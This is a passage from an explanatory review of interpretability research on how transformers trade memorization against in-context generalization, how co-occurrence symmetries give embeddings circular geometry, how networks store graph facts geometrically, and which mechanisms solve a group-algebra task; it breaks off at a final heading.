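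The formula also predicts that the time until a network returns to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The observed times grew this way, although the two latest crossovers came even later than predicted.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar trade-off from a different theory. They measured complexity in the trained networks themselves with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how tightly a solution constrains the parameters, and their measurements supported the explanation. To check that the two strategies weren't an artifact of comparing networks with two chosen formulas, they also recorded the outputs of networks trained on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks and found the directions in which these outputs varied most. The second direction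 corresponded to the difference between memorizing and ridge regression. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks moved toward ridge regression before turning to memorizing. However, the first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

### A race between circuits

Neither version of the trade-off describes how training moves a network from one strategy to the other. Gibson and colleagues propose a mechanism for their Markov chains. Suppose two circuits, *a* and *b*, each give a probability for the correct next state, and the network mixes them:

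$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training reduces the loss −log π̂, so it changes the gate ϑ in proportion to π̂ₐ − π̂_b. If circuit *a* gives the correct state a probability of 0.30 and circuit *b* gives it 0.20, the gate moves toward *a*. The gate also scales the gradients that training uses to adjust each circuit's parameters, multiplying circuit *a*'s by ϑ and circuit *b*'s by 1 − ϑ. Once ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit *b*'s gradient is a tenth of what it would be on its own. If the gate adapts faster than the circuits, an early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model adopts, even if the other would have been better in the end.

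At the lower boundary, the statistical induction head, which generalizes, competes with the circuit that memorizes from the frequencies of single states. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer when there are more. The model therefore memorizes when there are few chains and uses the induction head when there are many.

The induction head also forms abruptly, which helps make the boundary sharp. Neither of its two layers is much use without the other, so training stays on a long plateau. Gibson and colleagues analyzed a reduced network and found two weak regularities that move training off this plateau. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous state. The other is that the current state is slightly overrepresented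 in the history of states that often follow it, which rewards matching. The network learns both behaviors slowly until its attention becomes selective, and then the loss drops steeply. As their theory predicted, when they resampled the second-to-last state to remove the first regularity, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

They then tested the race by slowing the induction head in one experiment and speeding up memorizing in another. They slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by a factor of ten, without changing the network's computation. They also trained for ten times as many steps. The lower threshold roughly doubled. They sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold.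 Checks with few and with many chains showed that each change mainly affected the intended circuit.

Slowing one gradient, the first perturbation, is the cleaner test of whether the outcome depends on which strategy is learned faster, because it changes neither what the network can compute nor how well either strategy can eventually perform. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorizing, but it also allows a lower loss because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the prompt.

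### What each account leaves out

The slowed gradient is difficult to explain by loss and complexity alone. It changes neither Δ*L* nor the compressed size of either predictor, so the formula could match the higher threshold only with new values for its fitted parameters. The 64 networks that Gibson and colleagues trained near the lower boundary raise a similar problem. They had the same data, and the formula gives them all the same value of η, yet only some formed the induction head. A race between closely matched circuits would produce such a split, because small differences at the start determine which circuit leads.

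However, the race Gibson and colleagues describe depends on particular circuits. The urn network of Wurgaft and colleagues has no induction head, yet it also switches and later returns to memorizing. A race between other circuits may well occur there, but nobody has traced it, and we can predict the network's behavior from the trade-off without knowing its circuits.

The two accounts also differ about the upper boundary, beyond which a network should generalize however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to limited storage. They tested this by measuring how many chains their reduced network for task recognition could handle before it lost its advantage over the generalizing predictor. This number grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, as long as the vector was too small to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder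 cut the number by a factor of about ten, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be storing and retrieving the chains' probabilities rather than recognizing the chains. This is good evidence that storage sets a limit in the reduced network, but only indirect evidence about the full transformer, where the boundary is an extrapolation.

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't require a storage limit. As the number of tasks grows, Δ*L* approaches zero and the time until memorizing takes over approaches infinity. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a network can always reduce its training loss at least slightly by specializing in a finite set of tasks. On this view, the return to memorizing is increasingly delayed but always remains possible. Gibson and colleagues instead expect it to stop at a particular number of chains. Both accounts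 predict extremely long delays near the boundary, so ordinary training runs can't easily distinguish them.

The effect of network size fits both accounts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLPs memorized more, and that the fitted complexity penalty β fell exponentially with width. A wider MLP may reduce the penalty on complex strategies, or it may have more capacity to store tasks. These could be two descriptions of the same thing.

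### Generalization that fades

The return to memorizing is called transience, and because of it, the same data can produce different strategies depending on how long the model trains. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using a classification task with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight labeled images and then a ninth to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, though usually drawn differently. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

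To distinguish the strategies, the researchers replaced the familiar labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt. Only a network that reads the labels from the prompt can beat chance on this test. Accuracy rose early in training, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. In a second test, where the prompt contained no image of the character to be identified, accuracy slowly increased. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

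In-context learning declined even though copying from the prompt was enough to solve every training example. Training on more characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. With the total number of images fixed at 256,000, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each, perhaps because the network saw each character less often. Carroll and colleagues describe a related theory in which in-context learning is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough of them to do better by relying on what its weights have stored.

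Singh and colleagues also found that a penalty on large parameter values stopped the decline of in-context learning for as long as they trained, unless the penalty was too strong. This suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller parameters, which fits the idea that it is the simpler one. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies, greater width consistently helped recall from the weights but not in-context learning. They concluded that width probably slows the decline by reducing competition for space inside the network.

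### Competitors with shared parts

In-context learning can appear early in training even if memorizing eventually wins. The trade-off explanation is that in-context learning is simpler, and the race explanation is that it is learned faster. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a third reason, that the two strategies can share part of their circuits.

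The experiment used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and a shortened prompt of two labeled images and a query. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had label 25. The test prompt swaps the labels, so that X appears with 25 and Y with 24, and asks for the label of X. A network that relies on the prompt answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. As training continued, the network switched from answering 25 to answering 24.

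The network ended with a hybrid strategy, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. It had stored which label belongs to which character, but used this knowledge to choose a label from the prompt and copy it. If the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. If the label was present but attached to the wrong character, the network was right 98.7% of the time when the researchers counted only the two labels in the prompt as possible answers.

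Both strategies use the second attention layer to find a label and copy it, but the first layer changes. During the in-context stage, the first layer writes the preceding image into each label's position, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, each label position attends to itself instead. Experiments that combined weights from different points in training confirmed this. Giving the network its final second layer throughout training hardly changed its behavior after the initial plateau, while freezing the first layer partway through kept the strategy as it was at that point.

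This overlap helps in-context learning form. A new network made little progress for a long time on data that only in-context learning could solve, but a network given the second layer of one that had finished training on the ordinary data learned quickly. That layer had once served in-context learning, which might explain the result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with second layers from networks trained only on data that required the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching the network to the ordinary data no longer produced in-context learning.

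The researchers summarized these interactions in a small model with four vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

Here *a* stands for the part that only in-context learning needs, *d* for the part that only the hybrid needs, and *b* and *c* for the shared parts. Stars mark the target values, and ⊗ multiplies vectors so that a strategy works only when all of its parts are right. The last term raises the loss when *a* and *d* are both present, because they compete for the first layer. When μ is positive, even perfect in-context learning leaves some loss. In the simulation, *d* had 160 entries and *a* only 20, so *a* learned faster and approached its target first, then fell back to zero as *d* caught up.

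When μ = 0, the faster strategy persists. The researchers reasoned that in-context learning falls short in the real network because it has to match two different drawings of a character, whereas the hybrid matches a drawing to a label that never varies. They therefore changed the data so that the prompt contained exactly the same image as the query. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer, but this is weaker evidence because in-context learning had not completely faded there with the original data either.

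The two earlier accounts also fit this result. If exact matches remove the slower strategy's loss advantage, Δ*L* is close to zero and extra training should not make the network switch. The accounts differ on why generalizing comes first, but in all of them it later disappears because a competitor eventually fits the training data better. The shared second layer complicates the race, because the argument about gradients assumes that the two circuits have separate parameters, whereas here training one strategy also built part of the other.

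## How word and fact statistics give embeddings a geometry

The in-weights strategies described so far retrieve specific stored information, such as a character's label or the transition probabilities of a chain. A network can also use a geometric strategy, in which it gives items embeddings whose distances and directions reflect how the items are related, then derives answers from their positions. In language models, for example, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. How often words occur near each other in the training text can explain much of this arrangement.

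### From counts to coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from two kinds of frequency. *P*ᵢ is the share of word *i* in the text, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together within a short window. If words were scattered independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence matrix has one entry for each pair of words and measures the departure from independence:

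$$M^{*}_{ij} = 2\,\frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{P_{ij} + P_i P_j}$$

The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that occurs together three times that often, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together.

Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which predate transformers, learn only from these counts. They choose vectors so that multiplying the vectors of two words (taking their inner product) approximately gives the pair's entry in the matrix. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix only rescales when multiplied with it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embeddings:

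$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where Φᵢμ is word *i*'s number in eigenvector μ and λμ is the eigenvalue. An embedding with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* strongest eigenvectors and drops the others.

Take the four seasons, with invented entries of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for adjacent seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

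$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvectors are

| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first eigenvector gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle.

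The same thing happens with any number of words on a ring, as long as each entry depends only on the distance between two words. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. Let *C*(*d*) be the entry for two words *d* steps apart, and give the word at position *j* the number cos(2π*kj*/*n*), a wave that goes around the ring of *n* words *k* times. Multiplying the matrix with this wave adds up, for each word, the values of the wave at all other positions, weighted by *C*. The positions *d* steps ahead and *d* steps behind have the same weight, and

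$$\cos(\theta + \delta) + \cos(\theta - \delta) = 2\cos\theta\cos\delta$$

so every such pair contributes a multiple of the wave's value at the word itself. The result is therefore the same wave, rescaled by

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} C(d)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k d}{n}\Big)$$

For the seasons and *k* = 1, this gives 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Most waves also have a sine version with the same eigenvalue, and the cosine and sine together trace a circle.

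Slow waves dominate when nearby words co-occur most. In Wikipedia, the entries for months and for years fall roughly exponentially with distance. Karkada and colleagues calculate that this makes the amplitude of the *n*th wave proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²*n*²), where σ is the distance over which the entries decay, measured in half-years for the months. If σ is 1, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. A plot of the months' two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in other dimensions. Historical years form a line instead of a ring, so their embeddings lie on an open curve.

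### Months, years, chords and stars

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They counted co-occurrences within 16 words, gave closer pairs more weight, and calculated the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences depend on more than how far apart they are.

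They found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, when they recorded its internal vectors after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". A language model learns from much more than pairs of words, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to it, and some of its geometry has other causes. For example, Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors. For the US states, the strongest direction mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The other directions varied slowly across the map, as they do in a geographic model where co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states. The agreement is only qualitative, and the researchers chose the geographic model's two parameters by eye.

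Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for the months of the year on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry in the month matrix with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart preserved 87% of the variance. The predicted positions matched the first four dimensions of the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled labels give 0.35. On the once-a-year circle, consecutive months were typically 31° apart, close to the expected 30°.

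The theory also extends to data with other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted, and this symmetry predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor chords. The embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, whose co-occurrence depends roughly on their distance in the sky, the theory predicts waves on a sphere. The match in four astronomy books was only 0.55, but this is about what the theory predicts for such a small sample. The chord and star results rule out a simpler explanation, that embedding methods produce a ring of months whatever the data look like. The evidence for language models is still correlational, because none of these tests retrained a model on altered text.

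### Deleting the direct evidence

To test whether the circle comes from how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry between two months in the co-occurrence matrix to zero, as if months occurred near each other only by chance, and left the other entries unchanged. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. With embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

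The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so a month's position can be worked out from how often it occurs near such words. Suppose each season in the four-season example has ten words of its own, which co-occur with all other words exactly as their season does. If all sixteen entries among the seasons themselves are then set to zero and the embedding keeps only the three largest eigenvalues, the seasons still lie on a circle, with a radius of 0.58 instead of 0.63. With just one such word per season, the radius shrinks to 0.42. To reproduce the deleted entries exactly, the embedding would also need weaker eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which it has no room for. This is why Karkada and colleagues find the effect with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000.

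On real data, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Karkada and colleagues also proved a general version of this result for their model. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the entries among the twelve months always changes the same 144 numbers. The deletion therefore hardly affects the leading eigenvectors when the seasonal vocabulary is large.

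Filtering out the sentences that state a relationship may therefore not remove it from the embeddings. Removing the month circle would require weakening the seasonal pattern across much of the vocabulary. Likewise, adding a few sentences that pair the wrong months would barely change the circle, although a language model could still learn them as separate facts. Deleting whole sentences is a somewhat larger change than editing the matrix, because it also removes their other words, including seasonal ones. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) deleted all sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and analogies that relied on the pair still worked.

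### Adding on a circle

An embedding's position affects answers only if the rest of the network uses it. Researchers have traced this use most completely in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained on this task embed the numbers on circles and add them by rotation (as recounted by He and colleagues).

These circles can't come from pairwise counts. In a complete table of sums *a* + *b* = *c* modulo *p*, any two of the three positions contain every pair of numbers equally often, so the normalized co-occurrence matrix has no structure. The symmetry is in the triples, because adding one to both *a* and *c* turns one correct sum into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that moving a fixed number of steps along the ring only multiplies a complex wave by a constant, which makes waves suit this symmetry. A few shared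 waves can therefore replace the table's *p*² separate entries.

The embedding of a number *a* contains the pair [cos ω*a*, sin ω*a*], where ω = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency, meaning how often the numbers wrap around the circle. The network combines the pairs for *a* and *b* with the angle-addition formulas:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$
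$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

It then scores each possible answer *c* by

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. To add 9 and 5 on a clock, take the angles 270° and 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87 and their sines are −1 and 0.5, so the formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is two o'clock.

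A single circle separates the answers poorly when there are many of them. With 59 numbers and frequency 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.994. At frequency 15, the same neighbor is about a quarter turn away and scores −0.03, but the number four steps away scores 0.994. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify a number on the clock. A circle of frequency 15 gives roughly the remainder after division by 4.

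Recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, can use the same method as transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes one that also computes the cosine and sine of the sum. At frequencies 47 and 29, for example, the formulas fit its internal values with relative errors of 0.7% and 0.5%. Which frequencies a network uses depends largely on chance. He et al. trace the frequencies to the random starting parameters, so networks with the same training data can end up with different sets of circles.

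The data don't settle how a network uses its circles either. The formulas above describe the Clock algorithm. In the Pizza algorithm, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, the network adds the two vectors instead, and

$$\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b = 2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}$$

The factor containing *a* − *b* makes the signal depend on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 and 9 on the clock face, the vectors cancel, so a network that uses this algorithm needs other circles for such sums. Researchers can identify the algorithm by measuring how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit remains when the difference between the two numbers is fixed. Zhong and colleagues obtained 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several learning rules all scored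 between 0.976 and 0.990, which groups them with the Clock network. Checking only how well the Clock's formulas fit the outputs would not have distinguished the two algorithms, because those formulas explain 81% of the variance in the outputs of an artificial Pizza network.

Clock and Pizza networks can count as one strategy or two, depending on how much detail the description includes. They look more alike in a broader description, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds the same approximate remainders in both. Under either description, the networks rely on tokens with a fixed meaning.

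Karkada and colleagues suggest that circles may help language models complete prompts such as "Five months after November is". A month circle doesn't prove that a model uses it this way, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Memorizing facts without a pattern

Months and sums have regularities that make geometry useful. Many facts don't, such as which city is the capital of which country, so one would expect a network to store these as a plain list. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* by training networks on arbitrary graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. Each node was a token, and each edge was a fact to memorize, namely that one node is next to another.

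They distinguish two ways of storing the edges. In associative memory, the embeddings Φ are arbitrary, and a separate weight matrix works as a lookup table. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves contain the graph. In the simplest case, the logit for node *v* after node *u* is

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

The lookup table gives high scores only to pairs that occurred in training, while geometric memory also reflects how close other pairs are. For example, suppose the data consists of two separate paths, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3. In a table with 1 for each edge and 0 for everything else, A1 and A3 score 0, just like A1 and B3. If embeddings instead keep only the largest eigenvalue of each path, √2, all the A nodes point in one direction and all the B nodes in another. A1 and A2 then score 0.50, and A1 and A3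 score 0.35 even though that pair never occurred in the data. A1 and B3 still score 0.

To find out whether networks can use such relationships, Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave them a path-star task. In a path-star graph, many paths of equal length lead outward from a central root, each ending in a leaf. The network receives a leaf and has to name the nodes from the root to that leaf. The first node after the root is hard to name because the network has to choose among thousands of paths. The rest are easy because each node after that has only one possible successor.

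With a lookup table, the network would have to trace the path back from the leaf to the first node, one node at a time, before producing any output. Such a chain is very hard to learn, because getting only some of the steps right doesn't improve the answer and so gives no training signal. With geometric memory, the network needs only one step, which is to pick, from the possible first nodes, the one whose embedding is most similar to the leaf's.

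The graphs had 5,000 paths of five nodes, 10,000 paths of six nodes or 10,000 paths of ten nodes, counting the root. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on all the edges and on the path-finding task for 75% of the leaves, then tested it on the rest. Random guessing would find the first node at most 0.02% of the time. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, the transformer chose correctly for up to 100% of the unseen leaves, even when the path-finding examples trained it to predict only the first node. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

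Two further results connect this success to geometry. In the trained networks, leaves were embedded closer to the first node of their own path than to the first nodes of other paths. Freezing the embeddings, which forces the network to rely on a lookup table, made it fail at the task.

Networks do much worse if they have to read the graph from the prompt. When each prompt listed the edges of a new path-star graph, the transformer chose among the paths at random, even in small graphs with 2 to 20 paths. It learned to copy the successor of each node but never learned to choose the first one. For this task at least, storing facts in the weights gave the network relationships that it could not extract from the same kind of facts in its prompt.

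### The direction of the facts

Performance on the large path-star task also depended on how the training data stated each edge. If A is next to B, the data can contain "A B", "B A" or both. Networks trained on both versions found the paths. Networks trained only on edges pointing away from the root did poorly at listing the path in either direction. Those trained only on edges pointing toward the root had some success listing the path from leaf to root, which requires just one lookup per step, but failed to list it from root to leaf.

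The reversed edges contain no new information about the graph, and they don't state which first node belongs to which leaf. They may be necessary because language models that learn "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, a problem known as the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not determine whether leaving out the reversed edges damages the geometry itself or only the network's ability to use it. In small graphs, a geometry formed even when the data contained only one direction.

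### Why geometry prevails

Both kinds of memory fit the training data perfectly, so something other than the data must favor geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined four possible reasons and rejected all of them.

A geometry formed even when the researchers trained networks only on single edges, without the path-finding examples that might encourage a geometry by requiring knowledge of distant nodes. When later trained only on path-finding examples, such a network could learn to choose the first node, including for unseen leaves.

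In small graphs, the same architecture memorized every edge when the researchers froze the embeddings and trained the remaining layer. A lack of room for a lookup table is therefore probably not the explanation, at least for graphs of that size.

Geometry isn't easier to find than a lookup table either. In a wide network with a suitable learning rate, the table formed within two training steps, while the geometry took 100 to 200. Geometric memory also isn't much simpler. In graphs with about as many edges as nodes, storing a table of edges takes at most about twice as much information as storing a set of positions, and sometimes the same amount.

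This puzzle doesn't fit either explanation of the switch between memorizing and generalizing. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues should give equal weight to two strategies with the same loss and complexity. A race between circuits should favor the lookup table, which forms much earlier. However, the measures of complexity may be too crude, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow that a subtler one could favor geometry. One candidate is the flatness of the loss around a solution, which is closely related to the local learning coefficient.

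The researchers made more progress with a simpler network that has only an embedding layer and an output layer, which share the same weights. Its embeddings settled on a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, even when they had 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes. During training, the weaker eigenvectors faded from the embeddings until the gradient vanished. Leading eigenvectors describe the overall shape of a graph, which explains where the information about distant nodes comes from. But this network cannot store a lookup table, so it doesn't show why a model that could learn either a lookup table or a geometry learns the geometry. The transformer's geometry was also noticeably less regular, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

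Embeddings don't always develop a geometry. On a ring of 15 nodes, a network with small starting embeddings and no penalty on large parameters stored the edges geometrically. The same network stored them as a lookup table when the starting embeddings were much larger and the learning rate was low. Raising the learning rate or adding a strong penalty on large parameters restored the geometry. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the data permit more than one strategy, and the details of training determine which one the network adopts.

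A small change to the data can make the geometry more regular. In some networks, neighboring nodes ended up far apart and nodes two steps apart ended up close together, so the embeddings zigzagged along the graph. This happens because a vector is most similar to itself, so a purely geometric memory would predict that each node follows itself. If the data contain no edges from nodes to themselves, the network has to suppress this prediction, and the zigzag directions help it do so. When the researchers added such an edge to every node, most of the zigzags disappeared. They think this could also explain an earlier finding that adding identity statements to the training data helps models combine two facts.

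These experiments used artificial graphs and small or medium-sized networks trained from scratch, and attempts to get language models to combine facts stored in their weights have had mixed results. If language models do store facts geometrically, changing just one may be difficult, because moving an embedding changes a node's relationship to every other node, whereas a lookup table has a separate entry for each fact. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect this to complicate attempts to edit or remove facts stored in a model, and warn that geometric storage could lead a model to infer connections that don't exist.

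## Tokens without a fixed meaning and the symbolic mechanisms they produce

A network can place "9" at a fixed point on a circle only if 9 stands for the same number in every training example. Todd and colleagues removed this condition with an algebra task in which the letters get new meanings in every sequence, so a letter's embedding can encode which letter it is but nothing about its value.

### An algebra without fixed letters

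To generate a sequence, the researchers draw one or more groups at random. Some are cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements, which work like addition on a clock with that many hours. Others are the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon, which contain the rotations and reflections that leave the shape looking the same. The groups in a sequence have at most 16 elements in total, because the vocabulary has only 16 letters. Each element gets its own letter at random and keeps it for all 200 facts in the sequence.

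Memorizing the assignments isn't practical, since there are about 29 billion ways to assign letters to the ten elements of a single group. The network has to work out the structure from the facts in the prompt.

The main network was a transformer with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and 1,024-dimensional vectors. With 200 facts in the prompt, it could copy the answer to about 90% of questions from the same fact or its swapped version. The researchers therefore also tested it on prompts that contained neither. Its accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

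### What the network computes

A group of three elements, *m*, *n* and the identity *k*, can illustrate most of the mechanisms. The example for associativity uses a clock with five hours, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Rule | Prompt | Answer | Share of training sequences | Share with nothing to copy | Accuracy with 5, 50 and 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | mn = k, mn = | k | 67.9% | – | 100%, 100%, 100% |
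| Swapped (commutative) copying | nm = k, mn = | k | 12.1% | – | 92%, 98%, 99% |
| Identity recognition | mk = m, nk = | n | 4.2% | 28.7% | 94%, 99%, 98% |
| Closure-based cancellation | mm = n, mk = m, mn = | k | 2.7% | 39.1% | 57%, 97%, 76% |
| Associative composition | ac = d, cc = a, aa = b, dc = | b | 3.6% | 16.9% | 65%, 60%, 40% |

To calculate the shares, the researchers ran their five programs in this order, applying each one only to sequences that the earlier ones had not solved. A sequence that both copying and identity recognition can solve therefore counts toward copying. They measured the accuracies on the targeted prompts.

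The network never learned associativity well. In the example, *d* is *ac*, so *dc* is (*ac*)*c* = *a*(*cc*) = *aa* = *b*, which requires chaining three facts. Accuracy on associativity and cancellation is much lower with 200 facts than with 50, possibly because most training questions at that length can be answered by copying, which leaves little practice for the other rules.

The last-layer head that patching identified does most of the copying. If the prompt contains both versions, the head attends to the identical one. If the prompt contains neither, the head often attends to its own position and promotes no letter strongly.

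The head copies from a fact of the right form whether or not the rule holds in the group. In the dihedral groups, a swapped fact may have a different answer. For example, rotating a square and then reflecting it can give a different result from reflecting it first. On swapped-copying prompts from these groups, the letter the head promoted most matched the letter it attended to 97% of the time, but was the right answer only 32.5% of the time.

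**Identity recognition.** After "mk = m", the network answers "nk =" with *n* in two steps. One head raises the logits of both letters in the question, *n* and *k*. The copying head attends to "mk = m", which shows that *k* is the identity, and lowers the logit of *k*.

Todd and colleagues could control the two steps separately. They found a direction in the output of the last attention layer that separates questions containing the identity from all others, whatever the letters or the group. When they added this direction for questions without the identity, the network answered with one of the question's two letters 99.2% of the time, with almost equal logits for both. When they also planted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. With a false fact about the right-hand letter, it chose the left-hand one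 79.6% of the time.

**Closure-based cancellation.** In a group, multiplying *m* by two different elements always gives two different results. After "mm = n" and "mk = m", the product *mn* can therefore be neither *n* nor *m*. The group's letters are *k*, *m* and *n*, so the answer has to be *k*:

$$\{k, m, n\} - \{n, m\} = \{k\}$$

The network must determine which letters belong to the group (the closure) and which ones the facts rule out. Several heads help rule letters out. One attends mostly to the answers of facts that share the question's left letter, another to the answers of facts that share its right letter, and both lower the logits of those answers.

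To test this account, the researchers searched the last attention layer's output for a 16-dimensional part that carries the closure. When they transplanted this part from one prompt into another, the network gave the answer predicted from the first prompt's closure and the second prompt's eliminated letters in 99.9% of cases. Another 16-dimensional part worked almost as well for the eliminated letters, but only when identity questions were excluded. With them included, accuracy reached only about 75%, which suggests that the network solves those questions differently. The search optimized these parts to produce the predicted answers, so high scores alone would be weak evidence. But the same search failed at most other places in the network, which makes the result more convincing.

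The mechanisms appeared in a similar order in every run. The network first learned which letters belong together, then copying, then identity recognition and cancellation at about the same time, and finally associativity. Mixing several groups in a sequence raised the training loss, but the network learned faster on questions that copying can't answer. Sequences with only one group repeat facts more often, so copying alone solves more of them.

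### Groups and other structures it never saw

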